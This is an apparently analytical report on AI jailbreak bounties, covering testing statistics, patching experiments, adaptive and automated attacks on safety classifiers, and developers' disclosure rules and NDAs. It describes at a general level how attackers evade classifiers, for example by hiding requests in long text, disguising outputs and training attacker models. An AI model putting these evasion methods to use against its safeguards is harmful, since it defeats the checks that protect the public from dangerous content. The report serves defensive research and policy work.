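When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is better evidence than an unclaimed prize because the number of hours allows a rough calculation.

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*). For a 1,000-hour test, this chance is 5% when λ is about 0.003, or 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. If the test finds none, this rate is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be below 5%. The result is compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

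Three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours is one for every 333 hours of work. At $50 an hour, each would cost about $16,700 to find, which is less than the top reward in either company's standing programme. So even if all the assumptions hold, the test does not rule out that someone could profit by searching for a universal jailbreak and reporting it. To rule this out at a reward of $50,000, with the same confidence, Anthropic would need 3,000 hours without a success.

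Participants in the February 2025 challenge found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that was the true average rate, a 1,000-hour test of the same system would have found none 76% of the time, so a system with a known universal jailbreak could easily have passed.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. All four entrants who cleared every level in February did so in the last two of seven days. If successes were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The prize announced on the third day may have led people to work more towards the end, but even if 60% of the effort came in the last two days, the chance would be only 13%. More probably, the entrants were learning, as they had to pass the levels in order and each failure gave them information about the classifiers.

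An attacker who adapts can therefore do much better late in the search than at the start. Suppose 100 people test a model for 10 hours each and find nothing. If the rate of discovery is constant, the 95% upper bound on an attacker's chance of success in 200 hours is 45%. But if each person's rate rises in proportion to the hours they have already spent, the same result is compatible with that attacker being almost certain to succeed. Short attempts by many people reveal little about what one person could do in a month. In February 2025 the average participant spent about 11 hours.

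The result also depends on who takes part. Suppose only one person in 100 has the skill to break a system, and that person would do it within 10 hours. A panel of 100 randomly chosen people has a 37% chance of including nobody with that skill, and would then find nothing however many hours it worked. Developers try to avoid this by choosing experienced testers, but this leaves out people who refuse to sign an NDA, have better-paid work or intend to misuse what they find. A selected panel may also be far more skilled than most would-be criminals, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak is fairly good evidence that an ordinary user won't stumble on one. It is weaker evidence that a well-funded group that can train its own attack tools won't find one.

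The calculation, like the results of prize contests, leaves out any jailbreaks that testers held back. Testers may also stop too early. In the 2024 bounty, participants earned their full payment once their answers reached half the unguarded model's level of detail, so they had no financial reason to develop a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced a stronger attack.

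Someone later reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily took the model offline. Whether that report contradicts the earlier test depends on how many kinds of request the technique worked on, since a narrow jailbreak would be consistent with nobody finding a universal one in 1,000 hours. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the successor model, Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a technique could work on many requests without giving enough dangerous help to count as critical.

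## Experiments on patching a jailbreak and attacking again

A jailbreak report protects people only once the developer acts on it. The developer can patch the jailbreak much as the publisher in the opening example did, but with more checks.

### From a report to a patch

The developer first reproduces the jailbreak by running the reported prompt many times and recording how often it works. The developer also tries the technique on other harmful requests to see whether it is narrow or universal.

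One prompt is too little data to train a classifier, so the developer has a language model write hundreds of variants that use the same trick to ask for different things. The developer then retrains the classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything unusual.

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Almost any patch can look effective if the developer sets the threshold low enough and ignores false positives. For a fair comparison, the developer sets the old and new classifiers to block the same share of harmless requests and counts the attacks that get past each.

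False positives are slow to measure because they are rare. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and a patch doubles that rate. In a test on 2,000 harmless requests, the developer would see about two blocked instead of one, which could easily be chance. The developer would need something like 200,000 requests, of which about 200 would be blocked instead of 100. A shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything, can provide that many.

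If the results are good, the developer switches the new classifier on and keeps the reported jailbreak for testing later versions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) turned 28 jailbreaks, some of them submitted to Anthropic's bounty, into templates that can carry any harmful request. A developer can use such templates to check whether a new model or classifier has made an old jailbreak work again.

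### One example of each technique

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) were the first to set out and test this method, in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that attackers would eventually break any defence, and asked how well a developer could recover after seeing only a few successful attacks. They prepared an altered version of each of six known jailbreak techniques and kept these versions out of the training data. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a classifier that checked requests.

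The best patch was a retrained classifier. Given one example of each technique, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6%, and of the altered versions by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase would probably be a little larger on other data, because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

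Another patch used text-matching rules written by a language model. It also worked well against the original techniques, but lost much more of its effectiveness against the altered versions. How broadly a patch works therefore depends on how the developer makes it as well as on what the finder reports.

When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original and altered techniques. Using 1,000 generated variants per technique lowered this to 1.3%. A finder who sends one good example may therefore give the developer most of what it needs. If real patches were this broad, finders would also gain little by hoarding variants.

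These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave in their dispute with Google, since a few examples blocked most of a family of jailbreaks. But nobody attacked the patched classifiers. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. If a patch cut an altered technique's success rate fifteenfold, from 45% to 3%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

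Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may design attacks around it. They also point out that patching after the fact can interrupt misuse that takes weeks of conversation with a jailbroken model, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough to do great harm.

### Attacks aimed at the patched system

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how much it matters whether the attacker gets to respond. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan wanted to know whether safeguards fail because developers define harm badly or because they can't enforce their definition. To rule out bad definitions as the cause, they used a trivial one, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple".

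Researchers trained three small models to avoid a particular word, and all three avoided it on every ordinary test question. The researchers then used an automated search to find strings of text that made the models say the word when added to a question. With these strings, no model avoided the word more than 3.5% of the time.

The researchers then retrained each model on ten of the attack strings and tested it on ten new ones, which they had optimised against the unpatched model. The patched models resisted every time, so a developer who stopped there would have reported a perfect patch. But when the researchers ran the search again against the patched models, the models resisted only 0%, 7.7% and 8.7% of the time.

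The patch did make attacks harder. For one model, the search needed 2,300 steps instead of 500, and the string it found was three times as long. Unlike customers of a commercial chatbot, the attackers could also see the inside of the models and remove the standard formatting around the prompt. The attack on one model worked only after they removed this formatting.

The purple problem can easily be solved by checking each answer for the word "purple" and blocking any answer that contains it. Real harm has no such simple test, so a filter on answers is only as good as its definition of harm. A jailbreak report can reveal a gap in the developer's rules or a failure to enforce them. If the rules omit a type of dangerous request, the developer can correct them, and may close a large gap with one report. If the rules cover the request but the classifier missed it in disguise, the developer should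 expect more disguises.

Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests in their study of 12 defences. Only two of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks. One adds an optimised instruction to every prompt, and the other, called Circuit Breakers, retrains the model on known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the first and 100% against the second.

The other ten defences were against prompt injection and included retrained models, filters, and systems that use a hidden test to detect tampering. On one target, GPT-5 Mini, the standard set of known attacks never worked, with or without a defence, so tests using only those attacks could not distinguish useful defences from useless ones. An automated search that learned from its failures succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

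The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so adaptive testing need not take much computation. Nasr and colleagues offered people $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people might attempt a scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

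The crowd therefore did better largely because it included many different people, which is a reason for a bounty to recruit widely. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI's GPT-Red has already outperformed human testers on a replica of a later contest.

Some filters also interfered with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either of two filters in place. Most filters were small classifiers, and the automated attacker could see each filter's confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally hide. The results don't show that a larger classifier with hidden scores would fail as easily.

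### Redesigning a classifier

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions are a harder target. Sharma and colleagues trained the first version from a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model used the list to write thousands of training examples. If a report reveals a gap in the definition of harm, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

This version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Some attackers got past the first by scattering a harmful request through a long innocent text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request.

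Jailbreaks that use disguises can make a model's answers worse. In one test on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one of these jailbreaks and to 32% with another. Developers can't rely on this, because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that newer models lose less capability.

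More examples would not have helped the second classifier much, because it lacked the information it needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to select which conversations it should check. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

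| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per 100,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Combined classifier | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

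The savings are large and fairly certain. The refusal rates are low, and since some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, the share of harmless requests refused is probably lower still. But an average over all traffic can hide higher refusal rates for particular users. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on its own, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than a full classifier did, so chemists and biologists might have harmless requests refused more often than most customers do.

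The improvement in robustness is less certain because successful jailbreaks were rare. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in its 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Between rounds, Anthropic also changed the protected model, half the questions and the rewards. In the later rounds it paid a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail. This gave testers more reason to strengthen their attacks, so the final system may have faced a harder test than the first.

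Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a low-compute classifier first, using considerable effort and automated tools. That system would have looked much safer if Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone.

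This history partly supports Google's position. Retraining a classifier on a new example is quick, but Anthropic needed a new design to counter attacks that exploited the separation between its two classifiers. It then had to make that design affordable, and its papers on the first and final versions are a year apart. Anthropic also needed to see several attacks with the same cause before it could identify the weakness. A report that adds little to a classifier's training data may therefore still help engineers recognise a design fault.

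### When software can find the jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues tested leading models with jailbreaks assembled from 67 building blocks, such as ways of framing or disguising a request. A program made 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester made another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
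|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The counts may be too low, because the automatic judges missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly accepted only about 2% of failures. The expert's combinations worked best in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

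A developer would be unwise to treat 385 working combinations as 385 discoveries, because one person assembled them all from the same few dozen parts. Paying $35,000 for each, the top reward in Anthropic's standing programme, would cost about $13.5 million.

Results from two xAI models suggest that a safety improvement can be limited to one domain. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which included explosives and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

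The zeros for Claude and GPT need more caution. GPT-5.5 also passed this test in the summer, although AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in April. OpenAI may have patched the model in between, or the test's fixed list of attacks may have missed a jailbreak that a skilled person could still find.

Automated attacks that adapt have had some success against Anthropic's models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model and four kinds of attack to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, with no human expert involved. The study counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks produced 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. Fable 5.1, added later, gave 1,282, although it faced only two of the four kinds of attack. These figures count individual answers across ten categories of harm, so they don't contradict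 the finding of no universal jailbreaks for weapons or cyberattacks. They suggest, though, that a newer model can be easier to break in some respects.

More recent tools train a small attacker model against a particular target. The attacker writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's answer, and the attacker learns from the score. If the target refuses everything, every attempt gets the same score and the attacker can't learn. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, avoided this problem by starting with a weakened copy of the target that seldom refuses and restoring its resistance step by step.

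The experiments used requests about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs for which thousands of attempts by an untrained attacker had all failed. Against the open model gpt-oss-120b, attackers trained with the new method succeeded on 26% to 61% of single attempts, depending on the request. Against Gemma 4, Google's open model, success rates ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some training runs found no successful attack. Two other training methods mostly failed on these requests.

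But an older method did better when the researchers trained one attacker on eight requests and tested it on 39 others. It averaged a 60% success rate against Gemma and 63% against gpt-oss, compared with 44% and 54% for the new method. Such an attacker is hard to patch against because it writes a new prompt for each request. Blocking the prompts in one report would do little unless the classifier also learned to recognise new prompts from the same attacker.

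The new method favours the defender when a model stays on the developer's servers, because only someone with the model's weights can make the weakened copy. Outsiders could train an attacker on an open model and try its jailbreaks on the closed one, but attacks on Qwen did not transfer to Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest. If anyone can download the model, attackers and developers can use the method equally well.

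When jailbreaks are easy to find, bounties should reward different findings. A developer that has already run the best available tools doesn't need to pay $35,000 for a jailbreak those tools would have found. It may still want reports from people who notice a new kind of weakness, and could reasonably pay more for them. If the developer hasn't run the tools, outsiders will run them for the reward and submit jailbreaks faster than reviewers can check them.

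Automated attackers can also improve patches. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that kept generating new attacks as the model improved gave meaningful protection. A developer could likewise run an automated attacker against each new classifier and add the successful attacks to the training data. This would be more useful than adding a thousand paraphrases of one prompt, though the classifier might learn to recognize only that attacker's methods and remain weak against others.

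### Measuring what one report bought

The experiments leave a wide range of possible outcomes for a single report, from protection against most of a family to almost none once the attacker tries again. A developer can find out where its own patch falls by asking the finder to help test it:

| Test of the patched system | What the patch has achieved if it passes |
|---|---|
| The reported prompt | It stops people who copy that prompt |
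| The same technique with new harmful requests | It stops people who reuse the prompt as a template |
| Variants the developer has not trained on | It covers much of the family |
| A new attack by the finder, with a time limit | It makes the jailbreak harder to restore |

For the third test, the finder could hand over 40 variants before the patch, and a third party could pick 20 at random for training and keep the rest for testing. If the patched system blocks all 20 test variants, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar ones would get through. This result does not cover variants that the finder would invent after seeing the patch, so the fourth test is still necessary.

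The finder is well suited to the fourth test because she already knows the technique. Suppose she took 60 hours to find the original jailbreak. If she restores it in three hours, the patch adds very little protection against someone like her. If she fails after 20 hours, the patch has at least made her work harder. At $50 an hour, those 20 hours would cost $1,000, a small sum compared with a $35,000 reward. A second tester who has only read the report could show whether the patch also stops less experienced attackers.

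If the developer pays only for a successful new attack after the patch, the finder has a reason to leave her best variant out of the original report. If it pays only by the hour, she has little reason to try hard. The developer could pay an hourly rate plus a bonus for a new mechanism, with no bonus for a variant she could have included in the original report.

The retest should also check for false positives. For each variant, testers can write a harmless request in the same style, such as a real homework question for a jailbreak disguised as homework. If the patched system blocks most of these, it has learned to detect the style rather than the harmful content. These requests would reveal the problem much faster than a random sample of traffic, because few requests in such a sample resemble the jailbreak.

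Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Publishing only that figure would favor the narrowest patches, because a developer can block a single prompt within hours. The figure would be more informative if the body also published which of these tests each patch had passed.

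## What developers' written rules let researchers report and publish

A developer's written rules affect how willing people are to look for jailbreaks and report them so that the developer can patch them. The rules determine where a report goes, whether it can earn money, what the finder may publish, and how much legal risk she takes by testing.

### What 264 companies' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample includes sellers of AI applications and data-science tools as well as model developers. They looked for each policy on the company's website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

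Of the 264 companies examined, 168 had a policy for reporting flaws, though some policies were little more than an email address. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting any flaw. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, and 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. To test whether the sorting was consistent, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance, was 0.82 out of a possible 1, which is high. They then divided all 264 companies by their approach to AI flaws:

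| Group | Companies | Share | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Mention AI flaws and offer some way to report them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accept reports of flaws but do not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) |

(The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53, slightly more than the 48 that supposedly mention AI. The discrepancy is too small to affect the general picture.)

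A company in the "proactive" group may still reject jailbreaks. Google, for example, excludes them from its bounties. OpenAI is also in the group, and Piao and colleagues count it among eight companies that send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. Policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three companies accepted them. Piao and colleagues report this as an eligibility rate of 27% (three of 11), but three of 264 companies is about 1%.

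Companies were more willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all 9 mentions, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) in 9 of 10, and prompt injection in 10 of 14.

Eight of the companies said they excluded AI flaws in general because they wanted evidence of real impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five because such flaws are hard to reproduce. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch them.

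Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems, and the policies concentrated on technical flaws.

This gap is weak evidence that companies neglect jailbreaks, because a chatbot can insult or misinform someone without being jailbroken. The database also relies heavily on press reports, so it would probably miss a criminal who quietly got help from a jailbroken model. Companies can also act on AI flaws that their policies don't cover. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a serious prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI.

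### The rules at five large developers

The audit covers policies up to August 2025. Several of the largest developers have revised their rules since then, but most still exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties.

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bounty, in April 2023, and from the public safety bounty it launched in March 2026. Under its security rules, OpenAI doesn't pay people for getting a model to explain how to do bad things or write malicious code, and asks them to use a feedback form instead. Under the safety bounty, OpenAI may make an exception, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

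Few jailbreaks would meet both conditions. The people harmed by a biological attack are mostly not OpenAI's users, and the company originally objected that jailbreaks have no discrete fix. The exception might cover a jailbreak that depends on a software error, like the one in Anthropic's 2024 bounty that let the model keep writing after a classifier flagged its answer. OpenAI has a private programme for biological jailbreaks, open only to applicants it accepts.

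Anthropic also pays selected applicants for universal jailbreaks in biology. Since July 2026 it has accepted cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, and it neither pays for these nor requires an NDA. Neither program covers a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons, although Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as inviting reports of any safety concern about its models.

Google (2023) listed jailbreaks as out of scope when it first extended its bounties to generative AI. In October 2025 it created a separate reward programme for AI flaws and again excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback functions in its products.

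Meta limits its bounty for language models to privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract training data. xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, pays for reports of security flaws in its products and provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks.

| Where a jailbreak report goes | Who may report | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology programme | Accepted applicants | Yes | NDA covers all findings |
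| OpenAI, feedback form | Anyone | No | Only when OpenAI authorises it |
| Anthropic, biology programme | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone | No | Allowed at an agreed time |
| Google, product feedback | Any user | No | Google asks for reasonable notice |
| Meta, general feedback | Any user | No | No specific rule for jailbreaks |
| xAI, email address | Anyone | None offered | No specific rule for jailbreaks |

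In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first biology bounty that same month. But people who lack a relevant background, or whose jailbreaks fall outside the subjects these bounties cover, still have few places to report them.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

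Google's general objection is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. It had already given more specific reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* in 2024. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so reviewers struggle to assess the harm. They also have trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so eliminating them all may be infeasible.

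The point about sessions is a poor reason to ignore a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. It is reasonable when someone has only tricked a chatbot into swearing.

Duplicate reports are a more serious problem. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce them by reserving their top rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole set of dangerous questions. This discourages people from submitting narrower techniques, but someone at the company still has to judge whether a universal jailbreak is new.

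Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The patching experiments support this for known techniques, but not against a skilled attacker who tries again. Even if fixes do take long-term work, Google's conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer that expects a long research effort has more use for detailed reports. Anthropic, for example, knew what to redesign in its classifiers because people had shown it how they got past the old ones.

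Google's reasons, too, are mostly reasons not to pay for jailbreak reports. If Google accepted these reports at a dedicated address and offered no money, it would not need to decide who was first, but it would still have to read them, which could be expensive. In the first year of its generative AI rewards, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led to a fix. Reviewers sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video, because the model had changed or because the prompt worked only about once in a hundred tries. An open channel for jailbreaks would probably attract many more reports and lower their average quality.

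In 2024 Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to grade them and recognise duplicates. The grants would have been a sensible way to test Google's objections, but the programme it launched a year later still excluded jailbreaks.

### What the NDAs forbid

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", to anyone outside the programme. The same rule applies to the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models and the names of other participants.

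Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so it could publish a participant's jailbreak in a research paper while she still needed permission to discuss it. The published rules give no end date for the permission requirement and no exception for governments or other developers, though the contract may include some. They also don't state how Anthropic decides whether to give permission, or how long that takes.

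OpenAI's terms are shorter and at least as strict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Read literally, this forbids a participant from reporting that she spent 100 hours on the model and found nothing. Such reports would help outsiders interpret an unclaimed prize.

Both companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone can copy a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, so publishing one before the developer has patched it would be reckless. The answers it produced remain dangerous after the patch, because patching a model doesn't remove instructions from a published transcript. The test questions also need to stay secret, or future participants could prepare techniques that work only on those questions.

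Keeping a jailbreak secret can be justified even after the developer has fixed it. The patch may block the reported prompt but miss its variants, and publishing the prompt would make those variants easier for attackers to find. The jailbreak may also work on other models, as attacks on the best-defended model often did in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest.

The best argument against the NDAs as written is that the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. If it works on five and the finder reports it to one under an NDA, the other four also need to know, but the finder can't safely tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may report the same technique to a second developer. A finder who thinks the government should know has the same problem. The developer that received the report may not pass it on.

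Permanent secrecy also leaves no public record of how many universal jailbreaks have been reported to a developer or how long the developer took to patch them. Outsiders do hear about the tests a model passed, because the developer has a strong incentive to publish those results.

Some capable people will refuse these terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially if they may not get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead. If some of them would have accepted a temporary embargo, the NDA causes leaks it is supposed to prevent.

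The arguments for secrecy justify keeping working prompts, harmful answers and test questions confidential, possibly for years, but they are much weaker as reasons to hide the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer patched it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix, and to include exceptions for government bodies and other affected developers.

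Those exceptions carry a risk, since everyone who receives a jailbreak might leak it. If each of five companies has, say, a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. That risk is probably worth taking for a jailbreak that threatens all five companies' users, but not for one that works on a single model. A shared body that receives reports could decide who needs which details, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose.

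Developers already accept looser terms for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI asks finders to keep these flaws confidential until it authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. Google, whose slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", pays finders only if they allow time for a fix, but does not try to control what they publish afterwards. These policies work partly because engineers can usually fix a software flaw completely, but they do show that a large company can pay for sensitive reports without demanding permanent silence.

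### Legal risk and safe harbours

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, because the tester has to ask for forbidden content. The developer can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. It also summarises an earlier study, which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Longpre, presenting the brief's proposal in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, added that people without connections to leading developers worry about ruining their chances of being hired there.

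Researchers may also face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers, because a company might argue that someone who breaks its terms of use is no longer authorised. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop a company from bringing a civil case. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

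The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts circumventing the technical measures that protect copyrighted works. A cleverly worded prompt may not count as circumvention, but few independent researchers can afford to test that in court.

A developer can remove much of this risk with a safe harbour, and Meta's *Terms & conditions* contain a detailed one. Meta treats testing that follows its rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up copyright claims over bypassing its technical protections, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sues the researcher, Meta will make it known that her actions were authorised.

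It is doubtful whether these promises protect someone looking for jailbreaks. They cover security testing of in-scope products, and Meta alone decides whether a researcher complied. The Meta AI website is in scope, but Meta's bounty for language models covers privacy and security problems. A tester who gets Meta AI to explain how to build a weapon is therefore testing an in-scope product for something Meta doesn't count as a security flaw.

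Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that a safe harbour attached to a bounty may not cover flaws that the bounty excludes. OpenAI is a partial exception. Its security rules exclude jailbreaks from payment, but it promises safe harbour for research on model issues that follows those rules. The rules also require researchers to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, so a researcher who publishes without that authorisation may lose the protection.

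Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says this exception lets security researchers report problems through its feedback buttons. The exception makes a ban or a lawsuit less likely, but it isn't an explicit promise not to sue.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in roughly a third of the 168 policies. The clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Companies that mention AI tend to have fuller policies in every respect, so their interest in AI probably did not lead them to offer legal protection.

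In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, based on the one it had offered for ordinary software since 2022. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety as well as security, which would address the main uncertainty for jailbreak testers. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for security research, extortion does not count as good faith, and researchers should ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed. Shared wording means researchers don't have to interpret a different promise at every company. But it protects them only at companies that adopt it, and not every company that runs a bounty on HackerOne has necessarily done so.

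Even a generous safe harbour from a company cannot bind prosecutors or foreign governments. A promise not to sue may also leave the company free to close the researcher's account, and an automated system might do so before anyone has read her report. Anthropic largely avoids this problem in its bounty by giving participants separate access to a model for authorised testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic authorise some tests, within their biology programmes, of whether their models can be jailbroken in ways that threaten US national security, and OpenAI's safe harbour covers somewhat more. For most people outside these programmes, permission is still uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has written that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forbid researchers to run such tests, but that claim is now too broad.

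### Attempts to use the channels

Readers can't tell from the written rules what happens to a report after someone sends it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe their own attempts at reporting, but the accounts of two experienced people can't be used to calculate response rates.

Two reporting functions tested in Google's products had no place to describe a jailbreak method as opposed to one particular answer. The thumbs-down button lets a user label an answer as unsafe, but she gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. A separate form is for content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google warns that sending it doesn't guarantee any action. Google might be able to reconstruct the method if it also receives the conversation, but someone who had found 40 variants of a jailbreak would have no good way to explain what they have in common.

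Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the address the company gives for such reports, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email is little evidence of how xAI treats reports in general, but this one concerned a chemical weapon, and a well-run reporting channel would have flagged it.

Being well connected helps researchers only to a limited extent. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to it but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. The two have also had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which a newcomer with an equally serious jailbreak couldn't do.

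Both men are campaigning for a new reporting system, and the developers' side of these exchanges is missing. Their account is more reliable on matters others can check, such as what options Google's buttons offer, than on whether a developer was wrong to dispute a severity rating.

A promised response time would help people in Barton-Cooper's position. According to Piao and colleagues, 65% of the policies that mention AI include a commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the others. xAI promises no response time for jailbreak reports. Under the usual practice for software, someone who reports a flaw and gets no answer may publish it when the embargo ends. But publishing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon would endanger many people outside the company that ignored the report.

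## The 2026 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 jailbreak reports and the severity scale

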